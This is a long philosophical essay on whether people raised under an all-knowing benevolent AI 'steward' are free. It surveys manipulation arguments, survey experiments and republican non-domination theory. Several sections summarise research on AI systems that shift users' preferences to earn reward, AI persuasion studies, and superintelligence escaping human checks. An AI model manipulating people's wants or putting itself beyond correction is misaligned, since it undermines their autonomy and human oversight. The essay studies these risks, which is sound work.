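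The philosopher Robyn Waller has an argument that supports the critics of stewardship. She says a compatibilist can accept that Ernie is unfree and still reject the second premise, because Ernie differs significantly from normal people in a deterministic universe. The difference is that Diana had an *effective intention*, one that brought about what she intended, and she intervened to carry it out. If Waller is right, Bea could be less free than Ana even though their minds are identical.

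If the intention matters by itself, Waller's claim oddly implies that Bea is freer when her teacher came because of a staff shortage than when the same teacher came to inspire her. Yet Bea has the same abilities and opportunities in both versions, and would respond in the same way to anything that happened to her.

A defender of the claim could answer that being free partly means not carrying out someone else's design. The incompatibilist Robert Kane, who uses Skinner's *Walden Two* as an example of manipulation, describes human freedom as "freedom from every kind of control by others". But if the steward controls Bea in one version, it doesn't obviously stop controlling her in the other just because it doesn't care how she turns out, and some people would find its indifference worse.

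Pereboom's conclusion supports only the sceptical reading, on which nobody is free and so a steward takes no freedom away. Cova reports that Neil Levy and Kristin Mickelson also think the arguments lead to scepticism, but for different reasons. They take the arguments to suggest that nobody is responsible whether or not determinism is true. None of this supports the permissive reading, on which Ana and Bea are both free.

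Freedom may also come in degrees. *Manipulation and mitigation* discusses Patrick Todd's suggestion that incompatibilists need only show that a manipulated person is less responsible, not that she has no responsibility at all. Similarly, someone who thinks that Bea is mostly free may still think that Ana is freer.

### What ordinary people think

Psychologists have tested whether people outside philosophy share these reactions. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked 78 Americans to read about a government that ruins its own country's food supply. Workers hear on the government news that a nearby village has plenty of food, and they raid it and kill people. In one version the government caused the shortage on purpose to provoke the raid, and in the other by accident. The workers don't know the government's aims in either version. Readers still blamed the workers less when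 the government had planned the raid, by 0.62 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards.

Phillips and Shaw then gave 334 people a more closely matched pair of stories. In both, the government deliberately provokes a raid, but in one the workers attack the intended village and in the other a village on the far side of the country. Readers blamed the workers a little less for attacking the intended village (0.22 standard deviations). In another study, with 300 people and four different stories, readers agreed more strongly that someone had made the agents act if that person had intended the act, but they did not rate the agents' situation as more of a cause.

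In these stories several things change together. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, with 480 people each, designed to separate them. In one story, a tourist drops a nut from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and another man falls and dies. Murray and Lombrozo varied what the tourist knew and wanted, and asked people to rate how responsible the businessman was from one to seven.

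It made no significant difference whether the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. If the tourist also wanted him to jump, the businessman's average rating fell from 4.93 to 4.53, which accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation that other features of the stories left unexplained. The rating fell much further, from 4.49 to 3.43, when the tourist used a drug that made the businessman want to kill instead of a nut that gave him a reason to jump. The drug accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that manipulation reduces responsibility mainly when it bypasses a person's own reasoning.

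Whether someone wanted an outcome or merely foresaw it made a small difference, and that contrast is close to the one between the two versions of Bea's story. But the events in the businessman's story take only seconds, so it may be a poor guide to how people judge an upbringing.

Sripada's experiments come closer. He asked 240 people to read about Bill, who thinks carefully, kills a woman called Mrs White, and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses what he did. In one version, a Dr Z took Bill from an orphanage as an infant and scripted the main events of his life so that he would want her dead. In the other, Dr Z had the same plan, but another family adopted Bill and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the first version, 36 per cent agreed that Bill killed of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the second.

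Some participants may have assumed that Dr Z kept Bill ignorant. Sripada therefore gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an added paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had hopes and dreams like anyone else. This time 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will. The added paragraph closed more than half of the gap, but not all of it. It also makes Bill much more like Bea, whose steward gave her a good education.

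Sripada thinks that beliefs about damage to Bill's mind explain the difference. In a statistical model of the first experiment, two such beliefs accounted for 82 per cent of it: that Bill had acted on corrupted information, and that the killing did not reflect his "deep self", the person he really is. However, Sripada measured the second belief partly by asking people whether they agreed that Bill killed only because Dr Z wanted him to. People who object to Dr Z's purpose would tend to agree with that even if they thought Bill's mind was undamaged. The model therefore can't rule out that the purpose itself mattered to them.

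Most of these experiments involve killing, whereas Bea only wants to teach. Cova repeated part of Sripada's experiment with 391 people and added versions in which Bill saves Mrs White. Dr Z's influence clearly reduced how responsible people thought Bill was for killing her. It hardly affected their ratings of him for saving her, which combined responsibility with praise and reward. But people rated him as less free in both cases. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that he saved her of his own free will fell from 2.38 to 0.88.

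Cova also tested a version of Mele's story on 532 people. A goddess creates the zygote that becomes Bill, knowing that he will kill his aunt for her money or, in other cases, that he will found a homeless shelter. Across these cases, 88 per cent held him responsible, so most people did not share the reaction that the zygote argument depends on. In a second study, 1,111 people read about Bill finding a wallet, and 78 per cent of those who read the zygote version held him responsible. When Bill returned the wallet, they rated him somewhat less free if the goddess had created him than if she had only predicted what he would do (1.74 against 2.29). When he kept it, the ratings did not differ significantly.

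The goddess in Cova's first study knows what Bill will do, but the story doesn't mention whether she wants him to do it. The results therefore show how people react to a creator who knows what will happen and may or may not intend it. They suggest that many people would give Bea full credit for her teaching and call her free, but perhaps a little less free than Ana.

### Are these reactions evidence?

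People's reactions might be evidence that intention matters morally, or they might be a by-product of how people decide who caused what. Phillips and Shaw's stories about the two villages favour the second explanation. The workers' hunger and the government's malice are the same in both stories. It is hard to believe that the workers deserve less blame because the village they chose happened to be the one the government intended.

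Murray and Lombrozo found a similar pattern in the opposite direction. People held the tourist less responsible when the businessman wanted Cedric dead, even though the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. In the experiments that added only an intention, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. So part of the apparent reaction to control must have another cause.

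Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people track how firmly a result depends on each person involved. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he will look for a way around it, whereas iron drawn to a magnet will just press against an obstacle. Someone with an aim often achieves it even when circumstances change, so the result depends less on other people's choices.

This way of thinking isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose Bea's steward would have sent a second teacher if the first had bored her. Whether she stays in the valley then depends less on how she responds to a particular teacher than it does for Ana. The steward has this control over whether she stays because it is able and willing to try again. If it had only one teacher to send and no other way of influencing her, it could want her to stay just as much without having that control.

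Philosophers also disagree about whose reactions should count. Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about complicated theoretical cases are worth much, and would rather ask people who have thought hard about responsibility and remain undecided. Cova replies that responsibility comes from practices older than philosophy and is not a technical notion. Even if people widely agreed that Bea is less free, we could not tell from that whether the reason was the steward's purpose, its knowledge or its power.

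The philosophers' best evidence against Pereboom's example of a machine formed by chance has the same limitation. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz gave people the four Plum cases, along with versions in which a brain tumour replaces the manipulators. Participants judged that the tumour reduced Plum's responsibility significantly less than an intentional agent did. So ordinary people do treat intention as relevant, but this doesn't show whether they are right to.

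Entrapment law suggests another reason why intention seems important. In the United States, a defendant can plead entrapment if a government agent induced him to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed, but not if a private acquaintance tempted him in the same way. He would be equally free in both cases, so the rule seems to be about what the state may do to people. Similarly, Bea might have a complaint against a steward that designed her life for its own purposes, even if she is as free as Ana.

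### Parents, priests and advertisers

Ana's childhood was unusually free of other people's plans for her. Real children grow up among adults who want them to turn out in particular ways. Parents who belong to a religious minority choose schools to keep their children in the faith, and priests prepare those children for confirmation. Advertisers try to make children want things, and governments put approved opinions into schoolbooks, as China's did.

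Intention alone does not seem to make people less free. Few people would say that a woman who kept the faith her parents hoped she would keep is less free than one who came to the same faith by accident, and Carlsmith rejects the same idea about Bob. When we object to intended influence, we usually object to something else as well, such as an advertiser's lies or a school's refusal to let children hear the other side.

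Some of a culture's influence on people is intended, and some of a steward's might not be, so intention doesn't fully distinguish the two. A critic can still point out that the intentions of parents and governments are rarely effective in Waller's sense. Parents disagree with each other and with the school, children are stubborn, and even China's textbooks had only modest effects. Ana might well have stayed in the valley even if her mother had wanted her to become a sailor, whereas Bea would have become one if her steward had wanted it.

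## Can a steward that foresees its effects avoid choosing what people will want?

Suppose Bea's steward has no wishes at all about how she turns out. It still knows what each way of arranging her childhood would make her want, and it has to arrange her childhood in one way or another. This creates a problem that does not depend on its intentions:

1. What the steward does affects what Bea will come to want.
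2. For each thing it could do, the steward can predict what she will want as a result.
3. It has to do one of these things, because doing nothing has predictable results too.
4. So whatever it does, it settles what she will want, knowing that it could have settled this differently.

If the valley's teacher retires and the steward sends a keen mountaineer as the replacement, Bea will want to stay. If it sends a former ship's cook, she will want to go to sea. If it sends nobody, her uncle will teach her at home and she will want to farm as he does. A village that fails to find a new teacher leaves her future to chance, but the steward can't, because it knows what she will want even if it sends nobody.

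A person can choose a result without aiming at it. A man who books the cheapest flight, knowing that it lands in Oslo, has chosen to go to Oslo even if he does not care about the city.

No culture has this much foresight, though people within a culture have a little. Parents who send a son to a monastery school can guess what he may come to value. The Chinese officials behind the new textbooks got only some of the results they wanted. The steward's foresight differs from theirs in degree, but a steward with perfect foresight could never truthfully give the excuse that parents often can, that they had no idea how a child would turn out.

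A real steward might foresee less than this. Small accidents in a childhood may have large effects, as small disturbances do in the weather, and perhaps no intelligence could predict those effects years ahead. The steward would then choose odds rather than outcomes. If one teacher would give Bea a 70 per cent chance of staying and another would give her a 40 per cent chance, the steward still has to pick a teacher. It would also know fairly accurately how many children out of a thousand would stay.

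This shows that the steward is answerable for what Bea wants, but not that Bea is less free than Ana. Nobody owes Ana an explanation of why she loves her valley, because nobody was in a position to decide it. Bea can fairly ask why the steward gave her these wants rather than others, and it can't reply that it was only giving her what she wanted.

### Choosing between two schools

A steward has to choose a schooling for a girl of eight. Schooling A would make her want life in the city. Schooling B would make her want life in her village, and it is also what will happen if the steward does nothing. The steward knows how she would rate each life out of ten, both by the wants she has now and by the wants she would have after that schooling:

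| | By her present wants | By her later wants |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling A, city life | 4 | 9 |
| Schooling B, village life | 6 | 8 |

Her present wants favour B and her later wants favour A. To combine them, let w be the weight of her later wants, between 0 and 1, and give the rest of the weight to her present wants. The scores are then

A: 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

B: 6(1 − w) + 8w = 6 + 2w

A wins if 4 + 5w is greater than 6 + 2w, or when w is greater than two thirds. For example, B wins by 7.2 to 7.0 at w = 0.6, and A wins by 7.5 to 7.4 at w = 0.7.

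Perfect foresight gives the steward all four ratings but not w. Even the ratings are hard to compare, because the 9 and the 8 would come from women with different wants, and one of them might just rate more generously. If a third schooling produced women who gave every life a 10, a steward that cared only about later wants would have to choose that schooling.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person who expects her values to change should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Past selves count partly because she may be benefiting from their sacrifices. A doctor thinking of giving up medicine, for example, might owe something to her younger self, who spent years training for it. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a single correct set of weights, so two people in the same position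 may reasonably choose differently.

That latitude seems right when a person sets the weights for herself, since deciding how much to care about her future self is part of running her own life. It is less reassuring when a steward sets them for her. An eight-year-old can't set them, and parents have always done so for their children, for instance by insisting on piano practice. But parents disagree about how much the future matters, so some children like this one would go to the city and others would stay. A single steward that raised its weight on the future from 0.6 to 0.7 would send all of them to the city.

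### Rewards that an AI can change

The same problem arises in the mathematics engineers use to train AI systems. Engineers often describe an AI's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total score. The reward function usually represents what people want, and it stays fixed.

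Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that it stays fixed. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can score well by one state of mind and badly by another. The probabilities now take the form

T(s', θ' | s, θ, a),

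which is the chance that action a, in world s with a person in state of mind θ, will lead to world s' and state of mind θ'. The AI's actions can therefore change the standard by which people judge them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 by his original wants and +100 by the wants it produces. If an AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each based on what he wants at the time, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. The total is positive after three steps, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks do something similar, because each click reflects what the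 user wants at that moment.

If the AI judges everything by what Bob wanted at the start, and he was already a believer when it learned his wants, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Serving a person's original wants can also make him miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

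Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates music lessons but would love them after a year. Most people would want a teacher to persist with the boy and an AI to leave Bob alone. As Carroll and colleagues point out, we may therefore be unable to derive the right goal from the mathematics alone.

They compare eight objectives an AI could have when people's wants can change. To apply all eight to the girl, we need to know how she would rate the life she didn't get. Suppose she would rate it a 3 after either schooling.

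| Objective | What the AI maximises | Choice for the girl | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her score at each moment, by her wants at that moment | A, if her later years get more than two thirds of the weight | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The score of her whole life by her last wants | A | Her earlier wants count for nothing, so any influence that works is allowed |
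| Initial reward | The score by her first wants | B | It can lock her in, or lead her to a life she will hate |
| Natural shifts | The score by the wants she would have had without the AI | B | The AI can't help her to develop better wants, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only actions that leave her wants to develop as they would have without the AI | B | Often only inaction is allowed |
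| Myopic reward | The next step's score | B | Harmful influence can pay off at once, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The score by whichever wants are "correct" | Depends on whose wants are correct | Somebody has to decide which wants those are |
| ParetoUD | The best policy among those that every possible version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | B | Often only inaction is allowed |

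Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD ("Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable"), forbids A because the girl prefers village life to city life now and would still prefer it after B.

Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all favour B only because B is what happens if the steward does nothing. If a city school already existed, A would be the default, and ParetoUD would forbid B because a girl raised on A would rate village life lower. Constrained real-time reward would require A, and natural shifts would favour A as long as her later wants had more than a quarter of the weight. The girl and her ratings would be the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what inaction means in practice. It would be especially hard for a steward, because once it has run the schools for fifty years, leaving them alone continues a policy it chose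 earlier.

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI knows how people's wants will change, and the eight objectives still fail. They conclude that the difficulty comes from changing wants rather than from uncertainty about them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without any agreed theory of how to do it. That offers some reassurance to designers of AI assistants, but less to people living under a steward, because a steward can get the balance wrong for everyone rather than for one friend.

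### Counsel and manipulation

Perhaps a steward may select people's wants as long as it never manipulates them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that anyone can distinguish manipulation from other influence in a principled way. He thinks that people's goals are partly undetermined. If somebody doesn't yet know what she wants in the long run, there may be no fact about whether a conversation helped her find out or pushed her into a goal.

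According to Byrnes, we intuitively think of a person's will as a source of action with no causes behind it. If we trace Ahmed's action to his own will, we think he acted freely, and if we trace it to somebody else's, we think that person manipulated him. But Ahmed's deepest wants have causes too, such as his biology and upbringing. The better an AI understood those causes, the less use it would have for the idea of an uncaused will, and Byrnes fears that it would also have less use for the concept of manipulation. He also thinks that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether we approve of it.

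Byrnes worries about an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their norms. It might gradually shift those norms, thinking of each step as helpful advice, until people welcomed a life of drugged bliss.

Readers raised several objections in the comments. One was that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. One party tells another falsehoods, and the other acts on them in a way that serves the first party's aims. This seems right, and it shows that a very well-informed AI would keep at least part of the concept of deception. But this description doesn't cover an adviser who says only true things and chooses which ones to say.

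Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, distinguished a person's basic values from her plans. An AI may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell her harrowing stories about pigs to change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his case against Harms's earlier proposal to penalise an AI for changing people's values at all. Harms's distinction works fairly well for adults but is little help with a small child, whose basic values somebody has to form.

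Another commenter proposed that influence is counsel if it is for the person's own good, and manipulation if it is bad for her and good for the influencer. By that definition, nothing an aligned steward did would be manipulation, even rewiring people's brains in their sleep, so the definition must leave something out. A different commenter proposed consent as the test, since people knowingly ask therapists and coaches to change them. Someone pointed out in reply that some of these people later feel manipulated.

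Byrnes argues convincingly that no sharp line separates counsel from manipulation, but people can often use a distinction that has no sharp line. Beth's brainwashers were manipulating her, for example, and a librarian who answers a question is not manipulating anybody. A steward could avoid manipulation by staying well away from the doubtful cases, but it would still be deciding what people came to want.

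### Losing options without manipulation

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI whose only task was to do what people intend would tend to narrow their lives, even if it was honest and had no goals of its own. They use "agency" to mean the future availability of options that contribute to a person's well-being. Simple and predictable wants are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that gets better at satisfying wants may end up simplifying them.

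Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random events affect how much she values each option, she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option looks best and slightly raises her valuation of it. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ends up choosing a single option almost every time. The random influences largely cancel out, while the nudges add up because each one makes the favoured option more likely to get the next nudge.

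The simulated AI is truthful and knows exactly what the person values, so neither lies nor mistakes explain the result. But the result follows fairly directly from the rule that recommending something makes it more valuable. Real people also get bored and sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. The simulation shows that small, steady influences can matter more than large random ones, but not how often they do.

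Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat agency as a separate goal, with a penalty for any action that makes one of a person's worthwhile goals harder to reach. They concede that no system could calculate its effects on everybody's future options, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough guide. They criticize AI that serves people's intentions. A steward aims at people's good, so it would presumably protect their options already, if having options is good for them. But it would still have to choose between the two schools. The girl could be equally able to live in the city or the village after either of them, and what she wanted would still depend on which one she had attended.

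### How much AI influences people now

Researchers have mostly measured how far a chatbot can change an adult's opinion in one conversation, a much more modest ability than a steward's foresight. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

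Telling a model about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points on average. Facts worked better than psychological technique. Models instructed to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The small effect of personal information suggests that these models had little of the foresight that Bea's steward has. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave them at most a person's initial opinion, her reasons for it and nine facts such as her age and party, whereas the steward has known Bea since birth. The participants were also paid to take part, and a view about a policy is a much smaller thing than a wish to spend one's life in a valley. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what newer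 models can do.

Two later studies extend this work. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, while a control group chatted about topics such as recycling. Signing a petition is an action, though an easy one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four chatbots with videos of a human advocate. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations could last more than eight minutes, so the comparison can't separate a chatbot's skill from the extra time it had.

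Experiments like these show what chatbots can do when told to persuade. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, using an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health.

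Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its answers word for word. A few later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the users who gave ratings may have changed.

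The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to do or what she really values. But users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. An AI that learned only from approval might therefore learn to take over people's judgements, and people might thank it. The users may also have had good reasons to defer, as patients often do to doctors. Either way, their approval is weak evidence that their values are still their own.

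### Ways out

A steward could limit itself to means that engage people's judgement, such as teaching, evidence and argument. Bea's steward already did this. But there is never enough time to tell a child everything true and useful, so somebody has to decide what comes first, and the steward knows what effect each choice would have.

A comment on Byrnes's post suggests a stricter rule for dealing with adults. The AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but should not try to affect what they conclude. If Bea were thinking of moving to the coast, the steward would still foresee her decision, but it would not choose its explanations to bring that decision about. Byrnes rejects a looser version, in which the AI doesn't care what people end up wanting, because he thinks an AI can't explain anything difficult unless it cares whether people understand. The stricter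 rule largely avoids this objection because it requires the AI to aim for understanding. It is harder to apply to a three-year-old, who can't yet follow the arguments.

The steward could also refuse to predict what people will come to want. It might, for example, choose schools only by how well they teach reading. This would make it more like an ordinary education ministry. But it would still be partly responsible for what the pupils came to want, because it chose not to find out when it easily could have. It might also fail to prevent harm, such as when a child's schooling makes her miserable in a way it could have foreseen.

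Tossing a coin is less wasteful, because the steward could still use its foresight to rule out bad kinds of schooling before drawing lots among the good ones. For the girl, a fair coin gives an average rating of 5 by her present wants and 8.5 by her later wants, so she loses little whichever way it lands. The steward would no longer decide whether she came to love the city or the village, and it could not push a whole generation in one direction. It would still decide which kinds of schooling went into the draw and with what odds. It is also not obvious that the girl or anyone else would be freer, since they would have no say in the draw either.

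With an adult, a steward would do better to follow her own standards for how she should change. Many people want to become more patient but don't want to become addicted to heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't explicitly include preferences about which changes in one's wants are acceptable, and that adding them might help to capture autonomy. These standards can conflict over time. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and help her order some. Standards can also drift. A steward might make only changes that people approved of at the time, and after a hundred of them arrive at something the first generation would have found horrifying. That can happen in any culture, but a steward would have foreseen it. A newborn has no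 standards to follow, so this rule can't tell a steward how to begin.

The most detailed proposal is in *Constructive Alignment*, which tries to set limits to an AI's influence on people's preferences. An AI may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
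- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** It must not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence has a simple mathematical form. Let D_t be the distance, at time t, between the preferences we would expect her to have under the AI's policy and those we would expect under some baseline. The constraint sets a limit δ for each moment and a budget B for the whole period:

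D_t ≤ δ at every t, and D_0 + D_1 + … + D_T ≤ B.

Reflective endorsement doesn't help the steward choose the girl's school, because either school would produce a woman who prefers the life it led to. Epistemic integrity rules out a school that lies about the city, but allows an honest school of either kind. Empowerment under uncertainty may protect her least when the steward can best predict what she will want, because the steward then has little uncertainty to make it cautious.

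That leaves bounded influence. If the budget is small, the steward must choose B when village schooling is the baseline and A when city schooling is. If the budget is large, both schools are allowed and the estimate of her well-being decides. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open the baseline, the budget and which changes count as improvements. It also recognises that a baseline of no intervention is a bad guide where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The paper's requirements are meant to become stricter as a system's influence grows, so they would be strictest for a steward. But a steward has the final say, so it will set the limits on its own influence unless somebody else can fix the baseline and the budget.

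## Are people unfree under a kind power they could not resist?

If a steward limits its own influence on people, it can also lift the limit, and they could not stop it. Philosophers disagree about whether people would be free under such a power even if it never lifted the limit. They usually argue about an older case, asking whether a slave is free if his master lets him choose his own work, marry whom he likes and go where he pleases. The master has never punished the slave and has no wish to.

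### Two ideas of freedom

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. He accepted that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a good deal of it. If freedom is *non-interference*, the slave of a kindly master is free for as long as the master leaves him alone. *Digital Domination* (2025) says that Berlin's framework has become the usual one and argues that it overlooks a kind of unfreedom that matters for AI.

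Philip Pettit has done most to develop the rival view, freedom as *non-domination*. Its defenders call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on his master's will, with the free citizen, who could act as he wished whatever others wanted. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), the political theorist Frank Lovett and Pettit define a person as free in a choice to the extent that no other agent has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Interfering includes blocking an option, penalising it, threatening to do so, or lying about it. An agent with such an ability dominates the person even if it never uses that ability. The kindly master's slave is therefore not free, because he can do as he likes only while the master stays well disposed.

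Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating him. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks for it. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms. She would be dominating him if she kept the key because she had decided it was good for him. Republicans think that laws can similarly restrict citizens without dominating them, as long as the citizens control the state.

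Pettit is concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and choosing one's friends, not with every small power that one person has over another. He thinks people have enough protection in these liberties if they can look each other in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. He calls this the *eyeball test*.

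The question here is about social freedom, which Pettit distinguishes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* from free will and from the freedom that a weak-willed person lacks. A slave lacks social freedom even if he has as much free will as his master and more self-control.

### Friendly machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that even a pet allowed to roam the house can do so only as long as its owner permits it. People can be free under a government because they can check its power and, as a last resort, overthrow it. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people would not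 be free under it even if it were friendly.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about a system much weaker than a steward. He imagines a superintelligence with one limited task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate from time to time. He also assumes it is at least trying to do its job. But a formal right to override it is not enough if people cannot do so in practice. Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost argues that this remedy fails when the power comes from the capability gap itself.

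He adds that ordinary checks work fairly independently of one another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor and change its mandate. With a superintelligence, several checks would depend on whether people can judge its performance, so they would tend to fail together.

On Pettit's definition, Bea's steward dominates her, however well it treats her. Ana's culture can't dominate her, since it is not an agent, but people in her valley can. Her husband dominates her if the law gives him control of her wages, and so does an employer who can sack her for her opinions. Lovett and Pettit allow that social structures dominate people "in a derived sense" when they give some people this kind of power over others.

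This looks like a difference in kind, but some critics think a society can tyrannise people without any single ruler, and others think a sufficiently trustworthy ruler would not be a tyrant.

### Tyranny without a tyrant

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can be more oppressive than a government. The disapproval of neighbours reaches further into the details of life than the law does and leaves fewer ways to escape, "enslaving the soul itself". Suppose Ana, a teacher in a devout valley, loses her faith. No law makes her go to church, but parents take their children out of her class and the grocer refuses to serve her.

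Republicans can explain part of what is wrong when neighbours interfere with someone, knowing that others will support them. Mill also worried about people to whom it never occurs to want anything that isn't customary. This may be a serious loss of autonomy, but it isn't domination in Pettit's sense, because nobody in particular did it to them and nobody can undo it at will. Mill's argument therefore suggests that people with no master can still be badly off. A steward that protected unbelievers and encouraged eccentrics might leave people with more of what Mill valued than a narrow-minded village would.

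Theorists of structural domination object to the definition itself. Washington University in St. Louis' *On Domination and Subordination*, an abstract for a philosophy talk, points out that writers on "male domination" or "racialized domination" describe something more diffuse than one agent's power to interfere. It proposes that domination is the enforcement of inferiority. Lovett and Pettit note that nineteenth-century employers who would not hire women made them more dependent on marriage, but they still regard the husband as the dominator and the employers as sharing responsibility. A structural theorist can ask about a woman who never married, since the same customs keep her poor and powerless even though she has no husband to obey.

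She does seem to have a complaint, and it matters little whether we call it domination. But her complaint is about unequal cultures, so it would not apply to one that treated everybody fairly. It might not apply to a steward either, if all the people in Bea's valley had the same rights and chances. The republican complaint does apply to a fair steward, because a steward, unlike even a cruel custom, could decide tomorrow to treat them differently.

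### Could any crowd be a master?

Thomas Simpson accepts that domination requires agents but argues that no social order can be free of it. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them could control him by working together, though none could do it alone. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay in their favor.

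His more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of a caste that others once treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that every villager now rejects the caste system. Only their moral convictions keep them from attacking him. Pettit holds that a master's convictions don't make his slave free, and if he is right, the villagers' convictions don't make the Dalit free either.

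The problem is general, because some group of people could always overpower any individual. The state can protect her, but then somebody has to stop the state from dominating her. Republicans give this job to the people, who must be able to resist a bad government. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to resist the state is strong enough to crush any one of its members, so republican freedom is impossible. If he is right, Ana lacks it just as Bea does, and a steward would not take it away from anyone.

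Lovett and Pettit answer that a group that might form is different from one that is ready to act. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her if they acted together. But even if two of them wanted to, neither would know what the other wanted, and they would have no plan to meet. They might come to have the power to attack her, but they don't have it yet. By contrast, consider a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. If the white customers all knew that they would help throw him out as soon as one of them told him to leave, they dominated him even if nobody spoke.

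Similarly, the people as a whole can be ready to resist a government that cancels elections without being ready to attack a random citizen. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan to run down cyclists.

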